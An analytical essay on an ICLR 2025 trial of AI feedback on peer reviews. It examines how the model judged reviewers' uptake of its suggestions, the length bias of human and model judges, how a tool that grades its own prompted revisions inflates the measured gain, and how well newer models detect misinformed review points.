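Assigning all of a reviewer's reviews to the same group would have prevented the problem. This is awkward in some conference experiments. *Near-Optimal Reviewer Splitting in Two-Phase Paper Reviewing and Conference Experiment Design (2021)* discusses a trial at the 2017 WSDM conference on web search and data mining, in which every paper went to some reviewers who could see the authors' names and some who could not. The organizers had to divide the reviewers between the two conditions, and any division limits which experts can review a given paper under each condition.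 An experiment on feedback for finished reviews avoids this difficulty because the conference can match papers to reviewers as usual and then randomly assign the reviewers to groups.

Such a trial would have had fewer independent units, about 9,000 reviewers in each group, but still plenty to detect an effect of this size. Even with one review per reviewer, the margin of error would have been about one percentage point. ICML's 2026 trial randomized both papers and reviewers.

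### How a model judged incorporation

Checking 18,322 suggestions by hand would have taken a long time, so Thakkar and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had written the suggestions. For each suggestion, they gave it the original review, the updated review, the reviewer's comment and the suggestion about that comment, and asked it to explain its reasoning before answering true or false. They told it to count only clear and explicit changes, and to answer false if the original comment still appeared word for word in the updated review.

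That last rule is odd, because reviewers often respond to a request for detail by adding a sentence and leaving the rest alone. The reviewer who pasted in two questions about other visual tasks put them after the original comment and left that comment unchanged, so under the rule the suggestion should not count. Thakkar and colleagues nevertheless present the case as an example of incorporation, and most readers would agree with them. If the model applied the rule strictly elsewhere, the figure of 12,222 is too low.

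Another of their examples shows that a reviewer can incorporate a suggestion while agreeing with little of it. The reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of language models. The agent pointed out that the paper seemed to have results for Llama 2 and asked whether those answered the question. The reviewer then changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The suggestion clearly affected the review, so it counts as incorporated, but the authors had already answered the original question and now faced a request for a new experiment.

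To test the model's judgements, Thakkar and colleagues labelled 222 suggestions by hand, taken from 63 randomly chosen updated reviews. Their reported error rates imply these counts:

| | Model: incorporated | Model: not incorporated |
|---|---|---|
| Person: incorporated | 130 | 2 |
| Person: not incorporated | 13 | 77 |

The model and the person agreed on 207 of the 222 suggestions, or 93% (the preprint gives 92%). Thakkar and colleagues report a false positive rate of 5.9%, which they get by dividing the 13 false positives by all 222 suggestions. The usual false positive rate divides by only the 90 suggestions that the person had marked as not incorporated, which gives 14%. The model's precision was 91% and its recall was 98%.

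They then rechecked the 15 disagreements and decided that the person was wrong in ten. The other five were judgement calls, in which the model counted a partial change that the person thought too slight. This is a fair way to find labelling mistakes, but it only finds those where the model disagreed with the person. The person made at least ten mistakes in 222 items, and may have made others where the model gave the same wrong answer. A second person labelling every item without seeing the model's answers would have been a stronger check.

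Still, the errors are too small to change the overall assessment of the system. The model marked 143 suggestions as incorporated, compared with 132 in the original hand labels and 138 after the corrections. Scaling down the full count of 12,222 incorporated suggestions in proportion gives between 11,300 and 11,800, or 16% to 17% of all suggestions. The model overcounts slightly, as one might expect when it grades the uptake of its own advice.

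Models may not be reliable judges of revisions in general. *AutoSupervision* (Li, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests them on a harder task, using papers and peer review files from the journal *Nature Communications*. A model reads a reviewer's concern, the authors' reply and the revised paper, decides whether the revision resolved the concern, and cites the passages that support its decision. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best verification score, 0.501, where 1 is perfect. Some of the shortfall may reflect mistakes in the reference labels, which came from another model, GPT-5.5, although it could also see what the reviewers wrote in later rounds. The judge in the ICLR trial had an easier task because it compared two versions of a short text and did not have to decide whether the new one was better.

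A larger gap in the evidence is that some "incorporated" changes might have happened without the suggestion. If the control group is a fair guide, around 1,780 of the 5,031 updated reviews would have changed anyway. Only about 550 of the 5,031 incorporated nothing, so at least 1,200 of the 1,780 contain a change that the model attributed to the agent. Some of these reviewers were no doubt already editing and picked up a suggestion along the way, but others may have been planning to add the missing detail themselves.

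The trial's data would allow a direct test of how often a suggestion matches an edit by coincidence. Someone could run the agent on the original text of the 2,103 control reviews that changed, then have the model count how many of its suggestions the reviewers "incorporated" without having seen them. At 50 cents a review, generating the suggestions would cost a little over $1,000.

### Who accepted more

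Thakkar and colleagues suggest that early submitters updated more often because they were better organized and more engaged. Early submitters also had more time. Someone who submitted a week before the 4 November deadline had about two weeks to make changes, while someone who submitted on the deadline had eight days. The control group shows the same pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that feedback works better on early reviewers. Testing that would require comparing the gap between the groups for early and late submissions.

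Reviewers who received fewer suggestions incorporated a larger share of them. Much of this pattern would appear even if list length had no effect on acceptance, because the figures cover only updated reviews. A reviewer who rejects their only suggestion will usually make no edits and so be left out, which means that nearly all the reviewers with one suggestion in the data accepted it. Suppose that every suggestion had the same 17.5% chance of acceptance, whatever the length of the list, and that reviewers updated their reviews only if they accepted at least one. Among updated reviews, the share accepted would still be 100% for lists of one, 40% for lists of three and 28% for lists of five.

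A better test is whether long lists discouraged reviewers from updating their reviews at all, and there is little sign that they did. Updated reviews had received 3.64 suggestions on average, and the others 3.70. The number of suggestions wasn't random here either, because poor reviews attract more suggestions and may come from less careful reviewers. But the comparison doesn't suggest that a strict limit would have greatly increased the number of updates.

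Acceptance seems to have depended more on the reviewer than on the suggestion. If each suggestion had an independent 17.5% chance of being accepted, about half of the reviews that received feedback would have incorporated at least one. Fewer than a quarter did, and those usually incorporated several. Most reviewers either left their review unchanged or used most of the advice. An organizer who wants more uptake should therefore probably try to get reviewers to reopen their reviews, for instance by sending feedback sooner or setting aside a day for revisions, before working on the suggestions themselves. In the survey of ICLR reviewers, 57% of the 51 respondents said they had revised their reviews, more than twice the rate in the trial, so survey volunteers are a poor guide to how other reviewers respond to feedback.

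The type of suggestion made little difference to whether reviewers accepted it. Thakkar and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions into five clusters. Nearly half asked the reviewer to clarify a concern about methods. Reviewers most often accepted suggestions about adding specific analyses, baselines or references and those about theory and proofs, both at 18%. They least often accepted suggestions about figures and formatting, at 14%. Thakkar and colleagues describe the differences as not statistically significant, which is surprising with almost 70,000 suggestions. A four-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance unless the cluster on figures and formatting held no more than a percent or two of the total.

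All five clusters consist mainly of requests to make a vague comment more specific. The agent made too few corrections for the similar rates to show whether reviewers accept a correction as readily as a request for detail. Reviewers who accept that the paper already answers their question have to admit a mistake. They might resist that more, or they might be grateful to find out before the authors see the review.

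## Judging whether the revised reviews are better

A reviewer can accept a suggestion without improving the review, as happened when the question about Llama became a request for another experiment. To check for improvement, Thakkar and colleagues measured how much longer the reviews became and asked two AI researchers to compare 100 reviews before and after revision, without telling them which version was which.

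### How much the reviews grew

The word counts cover each review's summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, from first submission to the end of the review period.

| Reviews | Average growth in words |
|---|---|
| Control group | 7.0 |
| Feedback group, everyone assigned | 21.0 |
| Received feedback, not updated | 2.1 |
| Received feedback, updated | 80.3 |

Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the group randomly assigned to receive feedback and by 7 words in the control group, so the feedback added 14 words, or about a sentence. Thakkar and colleagues call this a 200% increase, but the percentage refers to the growth in length, not the total length of the reviews.

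The 80-word increase applies only to reviewers who chose to update, and people who update without feedback also add text. The preprint doesn't report how much they add, but its other numbers allow an estimate. The control group added about 157,000 words. If all of those came from its 2,103 updated reviews, those reviews grew by an average of 74 words. If the remaining control reviews grew by 2 words each, as reviews counted as unchanged in the feedback group did, the average for updated reviews is about 55. So updates after feedback were longer than unprompted ones, but not dramatically so. Probably half or more of the 14-word gain came from getting more reviewers to revise at all.

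Length is objective and easy to compute for all 44,831 reviews, but it can't distinguish useful detail from filler. It also penalizes one of the best revisions a reviewer can make, deleting a criticism that turns out to be false. Some useful revisions do make a review longer, since naming a missing baseline almost always adds words, and long reviews can be excellent. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) scored thousands of reviews automatically, and the top one was ten pages long. The reviewed paper's authors offered that reviewer co-authorship.

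### The blind comparison of 100 reviews

The two researchers preferred the revised version in 89% of the pairs. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 94%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

The selection of the pairs matters more. Thakkar and colleagues took them from updated reviews that had received three or four suggestions and incorporated more than 60% of them. They chose this cut-off because reviewers who updated incorporated about 67% on average, and they wanted to know whether an average updated review had improved. But a reviewer with three suggestions passes 60% only by using at least two (67%), and a reviewer with four must use at least three (75%), so every review in the sample was at or above the average. The sample excluded reviewers who used one suggestion out of four, as well as the nearly three quarters of reviewers who changed nothing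 after receiving feedback.

The 89% describes only cases in which the feedback had already changed the review. Even if it held for every review that incorporated at least one suggestion, which was 23.6% of those that received feedback, about 21% of the reviews that received feedback would have improved, and some of those would have improved without it. The researchers also only chose the better version of each pair, so the result doesn't measure how much better it was. A review that gained one useful reference would count the same as one that the reviewer had thoroughly rethought.

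Later work has sometimes misreported the finding. Sadallah and colleagues write that paper authors preferred the revised text in 89% of cases, but the judges were two researchers recruited for the purpose.

Still, there is a good argument for studying successful cases. If the agent had led reviewers to add words that made their reviews no clearer, or even worse, the judges would have picked the revised version about half the time or less. They picked it more often than that. Thakkar and colleagues also used people for this comparison, although they had a model that could have graded thousands of pairs.

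### Padded reviews at NeurIPS 2022

People who judge reviews are known to favor long ones. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested this with a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022. They took one review from each of ten papers and wrote a longer version with no new content, repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and spelling out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers. In one padded review, an objection that the paper had compared its method with too few others began, "The third and final con that I will point out pertains to". The original reviews averaged 268 words and the padded versions 755.

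The 458 evaluators were reviewers and area chairs of other papers at the conference. Each received a paper and either the short or the padded version of one review, and rated the review's quality from 1 to 7. Short reviews averaged 3.73 and padded ones 4.29, a difference of 0.56 points. When one rating of each version of the same review is picked at random, the padded version scores higher 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Area chairs were perhaps slightly less swayed by the padding, with a difference of 0.39 points against 0.58 for reviewers. The largest effect was on coverage, meaning whether the review deals with everything it should, which rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of how constructive the reviews were rose by 0.37.

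Evaluators also often disagreed. In a larger part of the study, with 24,638 evaluations of unaltered reviews, Goldberg and colleagues looked at pairs of evaluators who rated the same two reviews. Leaving out ties, the evaluators ranked the reviews in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the criterion. Random scores would give 50%.

The researchers also split each rating into three parts:

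$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality of review $i$ as evaluators in general see it, $b_j$ is how lenient evaluator $j$ is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. For evaluators who had not handled the paper, the estimated variances of these terms are about 0.58, 0.26 and 0.85, so only about a third of the variation in ratings reflects the review itself. That third isn't purely quality, because $f_i$ would also include any preference for longer reviews that all evaluators share.

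### How much of the 89% could be length

In a later abstract of *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg and colleagues warn that length bias can distort how effective language models appear in peer review. They cite the ICLR trial as an example of work this warning applies to.

Padding a review with 487 words raised its rating by 0.56 points. If the effect is proportional to the number of words added, 80 words would raise the rating by only 0.09 points, so the bias may be too small to matter at ICLR.

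But each NeurIPS evaluator saw only one version of a review, and differences between evaluators obscured much of the effect. The ICLR judges saw both versions of the same review. Most of the text was identical, so even a slight preference for the longer version could have decided many pairs. Even with the labels hidden, a judge could often have guessed that the longer version was the revised one.

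The agreement figures also suggest that these comparisons were easy. If two evaluators rank a pair of reviews in opposite orders 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, each picks the better review about 82% of the time. The ICLR judges chose the revised version more often than that. Either extra detail or extra length would make the choice easy.

On the other hand, a judge who has both versions can see exactly what the reviewer added, and would probably notice if it were empty. The additions that Thakkar and colleagues publish are substantive. Most of the 100 revised reviews probably were more specific, but the 89% figure may be too high.

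Two more comparisons would have helped explain why judges preferred the revised reviews. In one, judges would compare original reviews with copies padded with 80 words of filler. In the other, they would compare control reviews before and after reviewers updated them on their own. If judges preferred those updates 85% of the time too, the benefit would come mainly from revising rather than from the agent's suggestions.

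Thakkar and colleagues cite the NeurIPS experiment and suggest that language models could assess reviews more consistently than people do. That would not remove the preference for length, since Goldberg and colleagues point to several studies in which models also favored longer answers.

### Clearer judgements and borrowed questions

In the image classification case, where the paper's method is called "visual memory", the reviewer responded to the agent by pasting its two questions about other visual tasks into the review. One was "What unique challenges would arise in those domains?"

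The new comment is easier to answer. With the original, the authors had to guess whether the reviewer wanted a discussion, more experiments or a more modest claim, and now they can reply with a paragraph. However, the questions don't show what the reviewer thinks. If the reviewer considered the paper too narrow to accept, the paragraph won't help, and the authors will learn this only after writing it. The comment also still doesn't explain why classification alone isn't enough, although under the agent's instructions a specific comment should include such an explanation.

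In the federated learning case, by contrast, the revision stated the reviewer's own judgement more fully. Yet both revisions count as incorporated suggestions and lengthen the review, and a blind judge would probably prefer both to the originals. None of the trial's measures shows whether a revision states the reviewer's own view more clearly or adds points the reviewer hadn't thought of.

Copying the agent's questions can be acceptable, because the reviewer read them and decided to send them, much as people accept a colleague's wording. A good question can also help authors whoever wrote it. The origin of the text matters more to area chairs, because they treat reviews as separate opinions. In a third of the papers in the trial, every review was eligible for feedback from the same agent. If two reviewers made similar vague comments and pasted in similar questions, the area chair would think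 two experts had independently raised a point that came from the agent. Nobody seems to have checked how often this happened.

Simple text matching would give a first estimate of how much reviewers copied from the feedback. For each incorporated suggestion, one could find the longest run of words that appears in both the suggestion and the updated review but not in the original review. One could also check whether reviewers who copied a question later responded to the authors' answer, since a reviewer who ignores the answer probably never cared much about the question.

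### Possible measures of a better review

"Better" can mean several things, and a revision may help with one of them while making another worse.

| Measure | What it captures | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Whether authors can tell what is wrong, where, and what would fix it | The 100 pairs at ICLR; automatic scores from REVAS and from Kuznetsov and colleagues |
| Correctness | Whether the criticisms are true | No published test for review feedback |
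| Usefulness to authors | Whether the review helps them improve the paper | Author ratings at NeurIPS 2022, in a study without AI feedback |
| Help to the decision | Whether the area chair can judge the paper better | Area chairs' ratings at ICML 2026, for other kinds of AI help |
| Author complaints | How many reviews are bad enough to report | Planned for REVAS, with no published results |

**Specificity** is the easiest quality to measure, though people still disagree about it. When Sadallah and colleagues had three people rate the comment "The architecture used for the experiments is not clearly explained", two thought it gave the authors clear guidance and the third did not. Kuznetsov and colleagues reduce this subjectivity by counting features of the text, such as requests to the authors and references to particular sections or figures. They combine six measures, including length, into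 one score, which correlates at 0.5 to 0.8 with human ratings.

They used this score to compare conferences over time and found no consistent decline in the quality of the median review, contrary to the common complaint. Quality rose at ICLR in 2025, the year of the trial, though perhaps by a negligible amount. This is hardly evidence for or against the feedback, because only half of the reviews were eligible for it, most of those didn't change, and the conference may have differed from the previous year in other ways. Comparing the trial's two groups on the same score would be much more informative and, at about four seconds a review, would take around 50 hours of computing.

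**Correctness** is the most serious gap. Making a false criticism more specific also makes it more convincing, so it could harm the authors more than the vague original. Checking for this requires someone who understands the paper, or a paper whose flaws are known in advance. In a 1998 study described by Goldberg and colleagues, Callaham and colleagues took the second approach. They sent reviewers a made-up manuscript with deliberate flaws and asked editors to rate the resulting reviews. The ratings correlated somewhat with the number of flaws the reviewers found. For review feedback, counting the false criticisms that reviewers withdraw would be more useful, because the agent isn't meant to find new flaws.

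Authors can rate how useful a review is, but they favor reviews that recommend accepting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated one review recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and other evaluators had rated them about equally. Authors rated the favorable reviews 1.4 points higher out of seven. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes limiting such biases by releasing reviews to authors in two stages and restricting the length of what they see in the first.

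The bias toward favorable reviews would matter less in a randomized trial. If feedback doesn't change the scores, both groups contain about the same mix of favorable and unfavorable reviews, so the bias would add noise without favoring either group. Length bias would still favor the group that received feedback, because feedback makes reviews longer. Before the trial, Zou promised a voluntary survey of authors, reviewers and area chairs once decisions were out, but the preprint reports no survey results.

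On **help to the decision**, area chairs at ICML 2026 rated reviews slightly higher when reviewers were allowed some use of language models, partly because those reviews were longer. **Complaints** are less sensitive to small differences in wording, since few authors report a review for being slightly vague, but they would show whether feedback prevents the worst reviews. However, authors whose papers face rejection have more reason to complain, and a tool that improves ordinary reviews might not change the number of complaints.

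Measuring the average effect of feedback, on any measure, requires comparing random reviews from the two groups, including those that nobody revised. This is expensive with human raters. Feedback led to about 13 more updated reviews per 100, so even if each of them gained a full point on the seven-point scale, the group's average would rise by only 0.13 points. Given the variances estimated at NeurIPS and one rating per review, a study would need about 1,600 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The NeurIPS team collected far more ratings than this, so such a study is possible, but it would be a large project in its own right, and the ICLR team understandably settled for 100 chosen pairs.

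### When a tool grades the revisions it prompted

Automatic grading is much cheaper than human grading, but it becomes circular if the same tool is used both to request a change and to judge whether the change improved the review, as happened with REVAS.

Suppose a tool counts a comment as well grounded whenever it mentions a section of the paper. The tool flags 50 comments out of 100, and reviewers add a section number to 40 of them, so the pass rate rises from 50% to 90%. If authors would have had trouble locating only 10 of those 40 comments, the real gain is 10 and the measured gain is 40. (These numbers are invented.)

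A reviewer can also exploit the tool's mistakes to raise the score. Sadallah and colleagues examined comments on which GPT-4o's ratings differed sharply from those of most human raters. For actionability, GPT-4o gave the lower rating in 90% of these cases, and it tended to treat questions as vague even when they specified what to clarify. The team's smaller models, trained on GPT-4o's ratings, may have picked up the same habit. If so, a reviewer could raise the score by rewriting a good question as an instruction.

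Random rating errors also inflate the gain. Reviewers edit the comments that scored low, and some of those scored low by mistake. The tool rates them again after any edit, so the average score will tend to rise even when the edits change nothing of substance.

The ICLR team avoided the most serious circularity by having people judge quality and using their model only to grade whether reviewers had adopted its suggestions. Some circularity remains, because the comparison was meant to establish whether reviews had become clearer, more specific and more actionable, and the agent had asked reviewers for those same improvements. Testing a tool against its own aims is fair, and Zou and Thakkar claim improvements only in specificity, actionability and engagement. But a reviewer who adds a precise list of unnecessary experiments would do well on specificity and actionability.

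Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that people can game their measures too, and that designers of reviewing tools should allow for this. Using a different model as the grader would help a little, but the two models may share preferences, including one for longer reviews. A better check would use human judges who don't know what the tool looks for, and include some reviews where the revision removed a criticism instead of expanding it.

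## Mistakes the feedback makes and mistakes it misses

A feedback system can flag a review comment that was fine or miss one that was wrong. Thakkar and colleagues didn't count either kind of error in their ICLR 2025 trial, but reviewers' complaints and the trial's published suggestions show what needless flags look like. The best evidence on missed problems comes from other studies, which compared review comments with the papers.

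### Needless and mistaken suggestions

People interviewed for *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* often complained that the advice was generic. One reviewer remembered a suggestion to "add more references". Another said that a tool asking for more detail should explain how to supply it. Such advice is seldom wrong, but it would fit almost any review, so it gives the reviewer little help with the one they are writing.

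The agent sometimes asked reviewers for what they had already written. Thakkar and colleagues include one such suggestion as an example of a request about theory. The reviewer had asked how standard two of a paper's assumptions were, and wanted more justification, "e.g. other papers building based upon similar assumptions". The agent called this an excellent question and recommended asking the authors for examples of other work that relies on similar assumptions. It also suggested comparing the assumptions with those usual in the field, but following its main advice would not have changed the review.

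The agent also misread comments. One reviewer reported that the agent failed to recognize an action they had proposed to the authors and suggested others that would not have helped. Another reviewer had requested an experiment and explained why the paper needed it, and the agent suggested also asking why the authors hadn't run it. A misreading can do more harm than generic advice, because a reviewer who trusts it may add weaker requests that distract from a good one.

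The agent's requests for more explanation are harder to judge. One reviewer named several earlier studies that a paper had ignored and complained that the authors hadn't compared their method with a whole class of others. The agent asked which aspects of the earlier studies were most relevant. But its instructions give a very similar comment as an example of one that needs no feedback. That comment names two earlier systems and asks for a more careful discussion of the differences. By that standard, the agent's question was a nitpick. The authors might still have liked to know the answer, so a reviewer's annoyance doesn't prove that a suggestion was useless.

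### What the reliability tests can establish

The request about assumptions passed all four reliability tests, even though one of them is supposed to stop feedback that restates the reviewer's comment. The tests did stop some feedback, since feedback on 829 reviews failed twice, but that count doesn't measure how much bad feedback passed. Someone would have to judge a sample of the feedback that passed to find that out. Thakkar and colleagues developed each test on at most five cases and reworded it until it gave the right result on every case, so the tests have no known error rate.

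Since the tests check only form and tone, the agent relied on its critic to catch invented quotations and false claims. But the critic was the same model as the actors and read the same extracted text, so it would probably repeat some of their misreadings. A text search more reliably confirms that a quoted sentence appears in the paper, though it can't show that the sentence answers the reviewer's question.

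Nobody appears to have published an audit of whether the agent's suggestions were true. The acceptance rate doesn't measure this, since a reviewer can accept a false correction or ignore a sound one. An audit could start from existing labels. When Claude judged which of the 18,322 suggestions reviewers had incorporated, it also labelled each one as dealing with vagueness, misunderstood content or unprofessional language. Researchers could draw 300 suggestions from the misunderstood content group, if the group is that large, and check them against the papers. If 5% of the sample proved wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the whole group would run from about 3% to 8%.

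### Problems the agent left alone

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four types of factual error in a review comment. The reviewer may misread the paper, say that it lacks something it contains, assert something with no basis in it, or summarize it inaccurately. The ICLR instructions targeted only requests for something "obviously present in the paper", so they mostly covered false claims that something is missing.

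Quoting the paper works well for that type of error, since one sentence can show that an experiment exists. A sentence that refutes a mistaken reading of a proof is much harder to find. The agent also skipped the reviewer's summary of the paper, where a misreading may be easiest to notice.

The agent did flag the reviewer's question about Llama, pointing to a table in the paper that appeared to answer it. This was a good flag because the reviewer could check the table in seconds and still say they had meant something else. The authors no longer had to use part of their rebuttal to point to the table, though they did get the new request about Llama 3. The agent's suggestion lacked the verbatim quotation its instructions required, so the agent evidently didn't always follow that rule.

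Cases like this were rare because the agent was supposed to comment only when it was certain. The preprint doesn't report how many suggestions dealt with misunderstandings, but the labels from the incorporation analysis would give a count for the updated reviews.

Vagueness is also hard to detect. Purkayastha and colleagues found that, without their added classifier, the best open model they tried missed at least 56% of the most frequent problems in their data, which included lazy arguments and unclear wording.

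The agent never received the scores, so it couldn't detect a score that didn't fit the text. One interviewed reviewer wanted a tool to alert area chairs when a low score comes with a very short review. A few lines of code could do this without a language model. But the alert should only prompt a request for an explanation, since a short review may identify a fatal flaw.

The agent was also not meant to add criticisms that the reviewer had overlooked. It is instructed to return "Thanks for your hard work!" when it finds no issues, so a clear, courteous review that misses a fatal error in the paper could get that message. Finding such errors is a separate task, and models vary widely at it. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in real papers and found that three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share they detected.

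### How often reviewers are misinformed

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common misinformed review points are, a kind of error the ICLR agent might have looked for. Fifteen graduate students in AI, in groups of three with shared research interests, examined reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. They found that the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions, and that 15.2% of the stated weaknesses were wrong or had a false premise.

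Ryu and colleagues first had a language model divide each review into separate points. The students then used a scale from one to five to rate questions by whether the paper answered them and bare assertions by whether they were true. A point rated one or two counted as misinformed.

Weaknesses that reviewers supported with reasons needed more work, because a reviewer can combine a true observation with a false one. For these, a model wrote out the premises, including the unstated ones, and translated them into formal logic. A program then checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and a model checked whether the premises still represented what the reviewer meant. If either check failed, the model tried again, up to ten times. The students rated each premise separately, and an argument counted as misinformed if any premise was false.

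The percentages are uncertain, partly because the students agreed only moderately with each other. The median agreement across the five groups was 0.49, where 1 is perfect, and the lowest was 0.25. The students also chose the papers, which include several that became famous, such as ReAct and LoRA. Criticisms of unusually good papers may be wrong more often than criticisms of typical ones.

Still, the rates imply roughly two misinformed points for every three reviews. If ICLR 2025 was similar, the 22,467 reviews assigned to receive feedback contained about 15,000 such points. Even if the true number was half that, an agent that rarely commented on misunderstandings must have missed thousands.

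Ryu and colleagues then tested whether eight language models could find the same problems. The best overall, GPT-5, had a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.57, so more than half of its flags were wrong and it missed over 40% of the misinformed points. Models did best on questions and worst on bare assertions, where no model's precision exceeded 0.17. Many assertions were matters of opinion. When a reviewer called a paper's findings "somewhat trivial", the students mostly didn't mark this as misinformed, but two Claude models did, after listing the paper's contributions.

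Another error came from checking wording too literally. A reviewer argued that a paper's title was misleading because its method merely reused a standard instruction, "let's do this step by step", with different examples. All three students rated the premise about the instruction as fully true, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated it false because the paper's wording was "Let's think step by step".

A quibble like that is enough to get the entire argument flagged, because the rule requires only one false premise. The arguments had about four premises each, so a model that wrongly rejected 5% of true premises, independently of one another, would flag about 19% of sound arguments. Checking premises separately still worked better than judging the argument as a whole. GPT-5's F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 0.48 with separate premises and 0.22 without.

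### Precision against recall

Suppose reviewers state 1,000 weaknesses and 152 are misinformed, the rate Ryu and colleagues found. A liberal detector that catches 70% of these and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 848 would make about 106 right flags and 85 wrong ones. A cautious detector that catches 30% and raises a false alarm on 2% would make about 46 right flags and 17 wrong ones. Nearly half of the liberal detector's flags are wrong because its 10% false-alarm rate applies to a much larger group than the 152 misinformed weaknesses.

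The table compares these invented detectors with three of the models Ryu and colleagues tested. The models' rows are calculated for the same 1,000 weaknesses, using each model's precision and recall on weaknesses with stated reasons.

| Detector | Right flags | Wrong flags | Misinformed points missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal (invented) | 106 | 85 | 46 |
| Cautious (invented) | 46 | 17 | 106 |
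| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 102 | 185 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 119 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 30 | 116 |

Moving from the cautious to the liberal detector adds about 61 right flags and 68 wrong ones. The change is worthwhile if a wrong flag does slightly less harm than a right one does good. A careful reviewer can dismiss a wrong flag in a minute if it is phrased as a question and comes with a quotation, which favors the liberal detector.

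The case for caution is that not all reviewers are careful, and authors can catch only one of the two errors. If the system misses a false criticism, the authors know their own paper and have good reason to correct the reviewer in the rebuttal. If a false flag leads a reviewer to delete a valid criticism, the authors never see it, and they would have little reason to raise it themselves. Rebuttals don't always persuade reviewers, so misses still do harm. But the ICLR team's caution seems right for a first deployment, with a model from mid-2024 and an unknown error rate.

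A builder could also make the setting adjustable. *TADDLE* (2026) describes a checker for AI-written reviews that must support each verdict with a short quotation or citation and label its confidence high, medium or low. A conference could send reviewers only the high-confidence flags, which would help if those flags are right more often.

### Results from newer models

Song and colleagues gathered 9,267 labelled review comments on 217 papers, partly by reusing the data from *ReviewScore*. In one comment, a reviewer objected that a technique had been tested only on Gopher, a model not publicly available. The paper has a section on reproducing the technique with public material, and that section refers to an appendix with results for an open model. An agent like ICLR's could have quoted that section.

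They asked GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, how likely each comment was to be correct. They then measured how often it scored a randomly chosen correct comment above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 reached 63% on reviews in natural language processing, 67% in machine learning and 68% in the natural sciences. Reasoning before answering helped it a lot in natural language processing, where it otherwise did no better than guessing, but made almost no difference in machine learning. Disputable labels may explain some of the shortfall. The strongest current models may do better, but there seem to be no results for them on this task.

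These scores are far below those of the invented detectors. If the model's scores for true and false comments follow bell curves of equal width, the liberal detector would score about 90% on this measure and the cautious one about 86%.

Errors were also rarer in this collection, at 4.8% of comments in natural language processing and 2.5% in the natural sciences. Song and colleagues exclude errors of judgement, and many of the comments are short, which leaves less room for a false premise. Under the same bell-curve assumption, GPT-5.5 with a 10% false-alarm rate would correctly flag about 10 of every 1,000 comments in natural language processing and wrongly flag about 95, and few reviewers would keep reading feedback with so many false alarms.

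The system that Song and colleagues propose mainly saves money. A language model that doesn't see the paper rewrites a review comment as explicit premises, and a cheaper model estimates the probability that each premise is true. The lowest probability becomes the comment's score. The system matched GPT-5.5's accuracy at about half the cost, so a conference could afford to check more comments, but each check would be no more reliable than GPT-5.5's.

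A paper also often lacks the information needed to settle a reviewer's claim about it, and better models may not remove this obstacle. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) took 800 claims from reviews at NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024. Two language models compared each claim with the paper, and a person settled their disagreements. This procedure left 359 of the claims (45%) undecided. When it used the discussion between authors and reviewers instead of the paper, it left only 84 undecided.

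Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also tested five smaller models on 300 claims with labels checked by people. Given passages retrieved from the paper, the models chose the correct label out of four 23% to 34% of the time, depending on the setup. Always answering "partially supported" would have been correct 36% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the labels appear to reflect the authors' replies, which the models didn't see.

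Authors' replies seem to help. When Ryu and colleagues gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, its F1 on weaknesses with stated reasons rose from 0.40 to 0.49, though it did no better on questions. Reviewers get feedback before authors reply, so a check for false claims might work better after the rebuttal, with the results going to the area chair.

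## How reviewers respond, and what changes in discussion and decisions

Reviewers at ICLR 2025 were lukewarm about the AI feedback on their reviews. For *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues surveyed 51 of them and interviewed nine. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, those surveyed rated the feedback 4.51 on average for relevance and 3.88 for being constructive.

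### A small sample of volunteers

Chen and colleagues advertised the survey on university mailing lists and social media, and with flyers at the conference in Singapore. It ran from January to May 2025, so people answered two to seven months after getting the feedback. Participants received a £5 voucher for the survey and another £10 for an interview. The researchers kept 51 of the 92 responses and excluded the rest as incomplete or ineligible.

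Only people who had used the feedback tool were eligible for the questionnaire on reviewing, which excluded reviewers who never opened the email. Participants spent about 20 minutes on it. They were probably more engaged than most reviewers, which would help explain why they revised so much more often than reviewers in the trial.

The sample also looks unusually junior. Just over half of respondents gave their career stage as a bachelor's or master's degree, completed or in progress. When Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers and area chairs at ICML 2026, about 1% said they were undergraduates or master's students. The questions differ, since a working engineer with a master's degree would count only in the first figure, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues checked that the answers were complete and on topic, but they don't describe checking respondents against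 ICLR's list of reviewers.

| Statement | Average agreement (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| I considered revising my review | 4.59 |
| The feedback was relevant | 4.51 |
| I would use such a tool again | 4.49 |
| The feedback was inappropriate | 4.39 |
| The feedback was useful | 4.24 |
| The feedback was actionable | 4.22 |
| It improved my performance | 4.22 |
| I feel less ownership of my review | 3.94 |
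| The feedback was constructive | 3.88 |
| I feel less accountable for my review | 3.63 |

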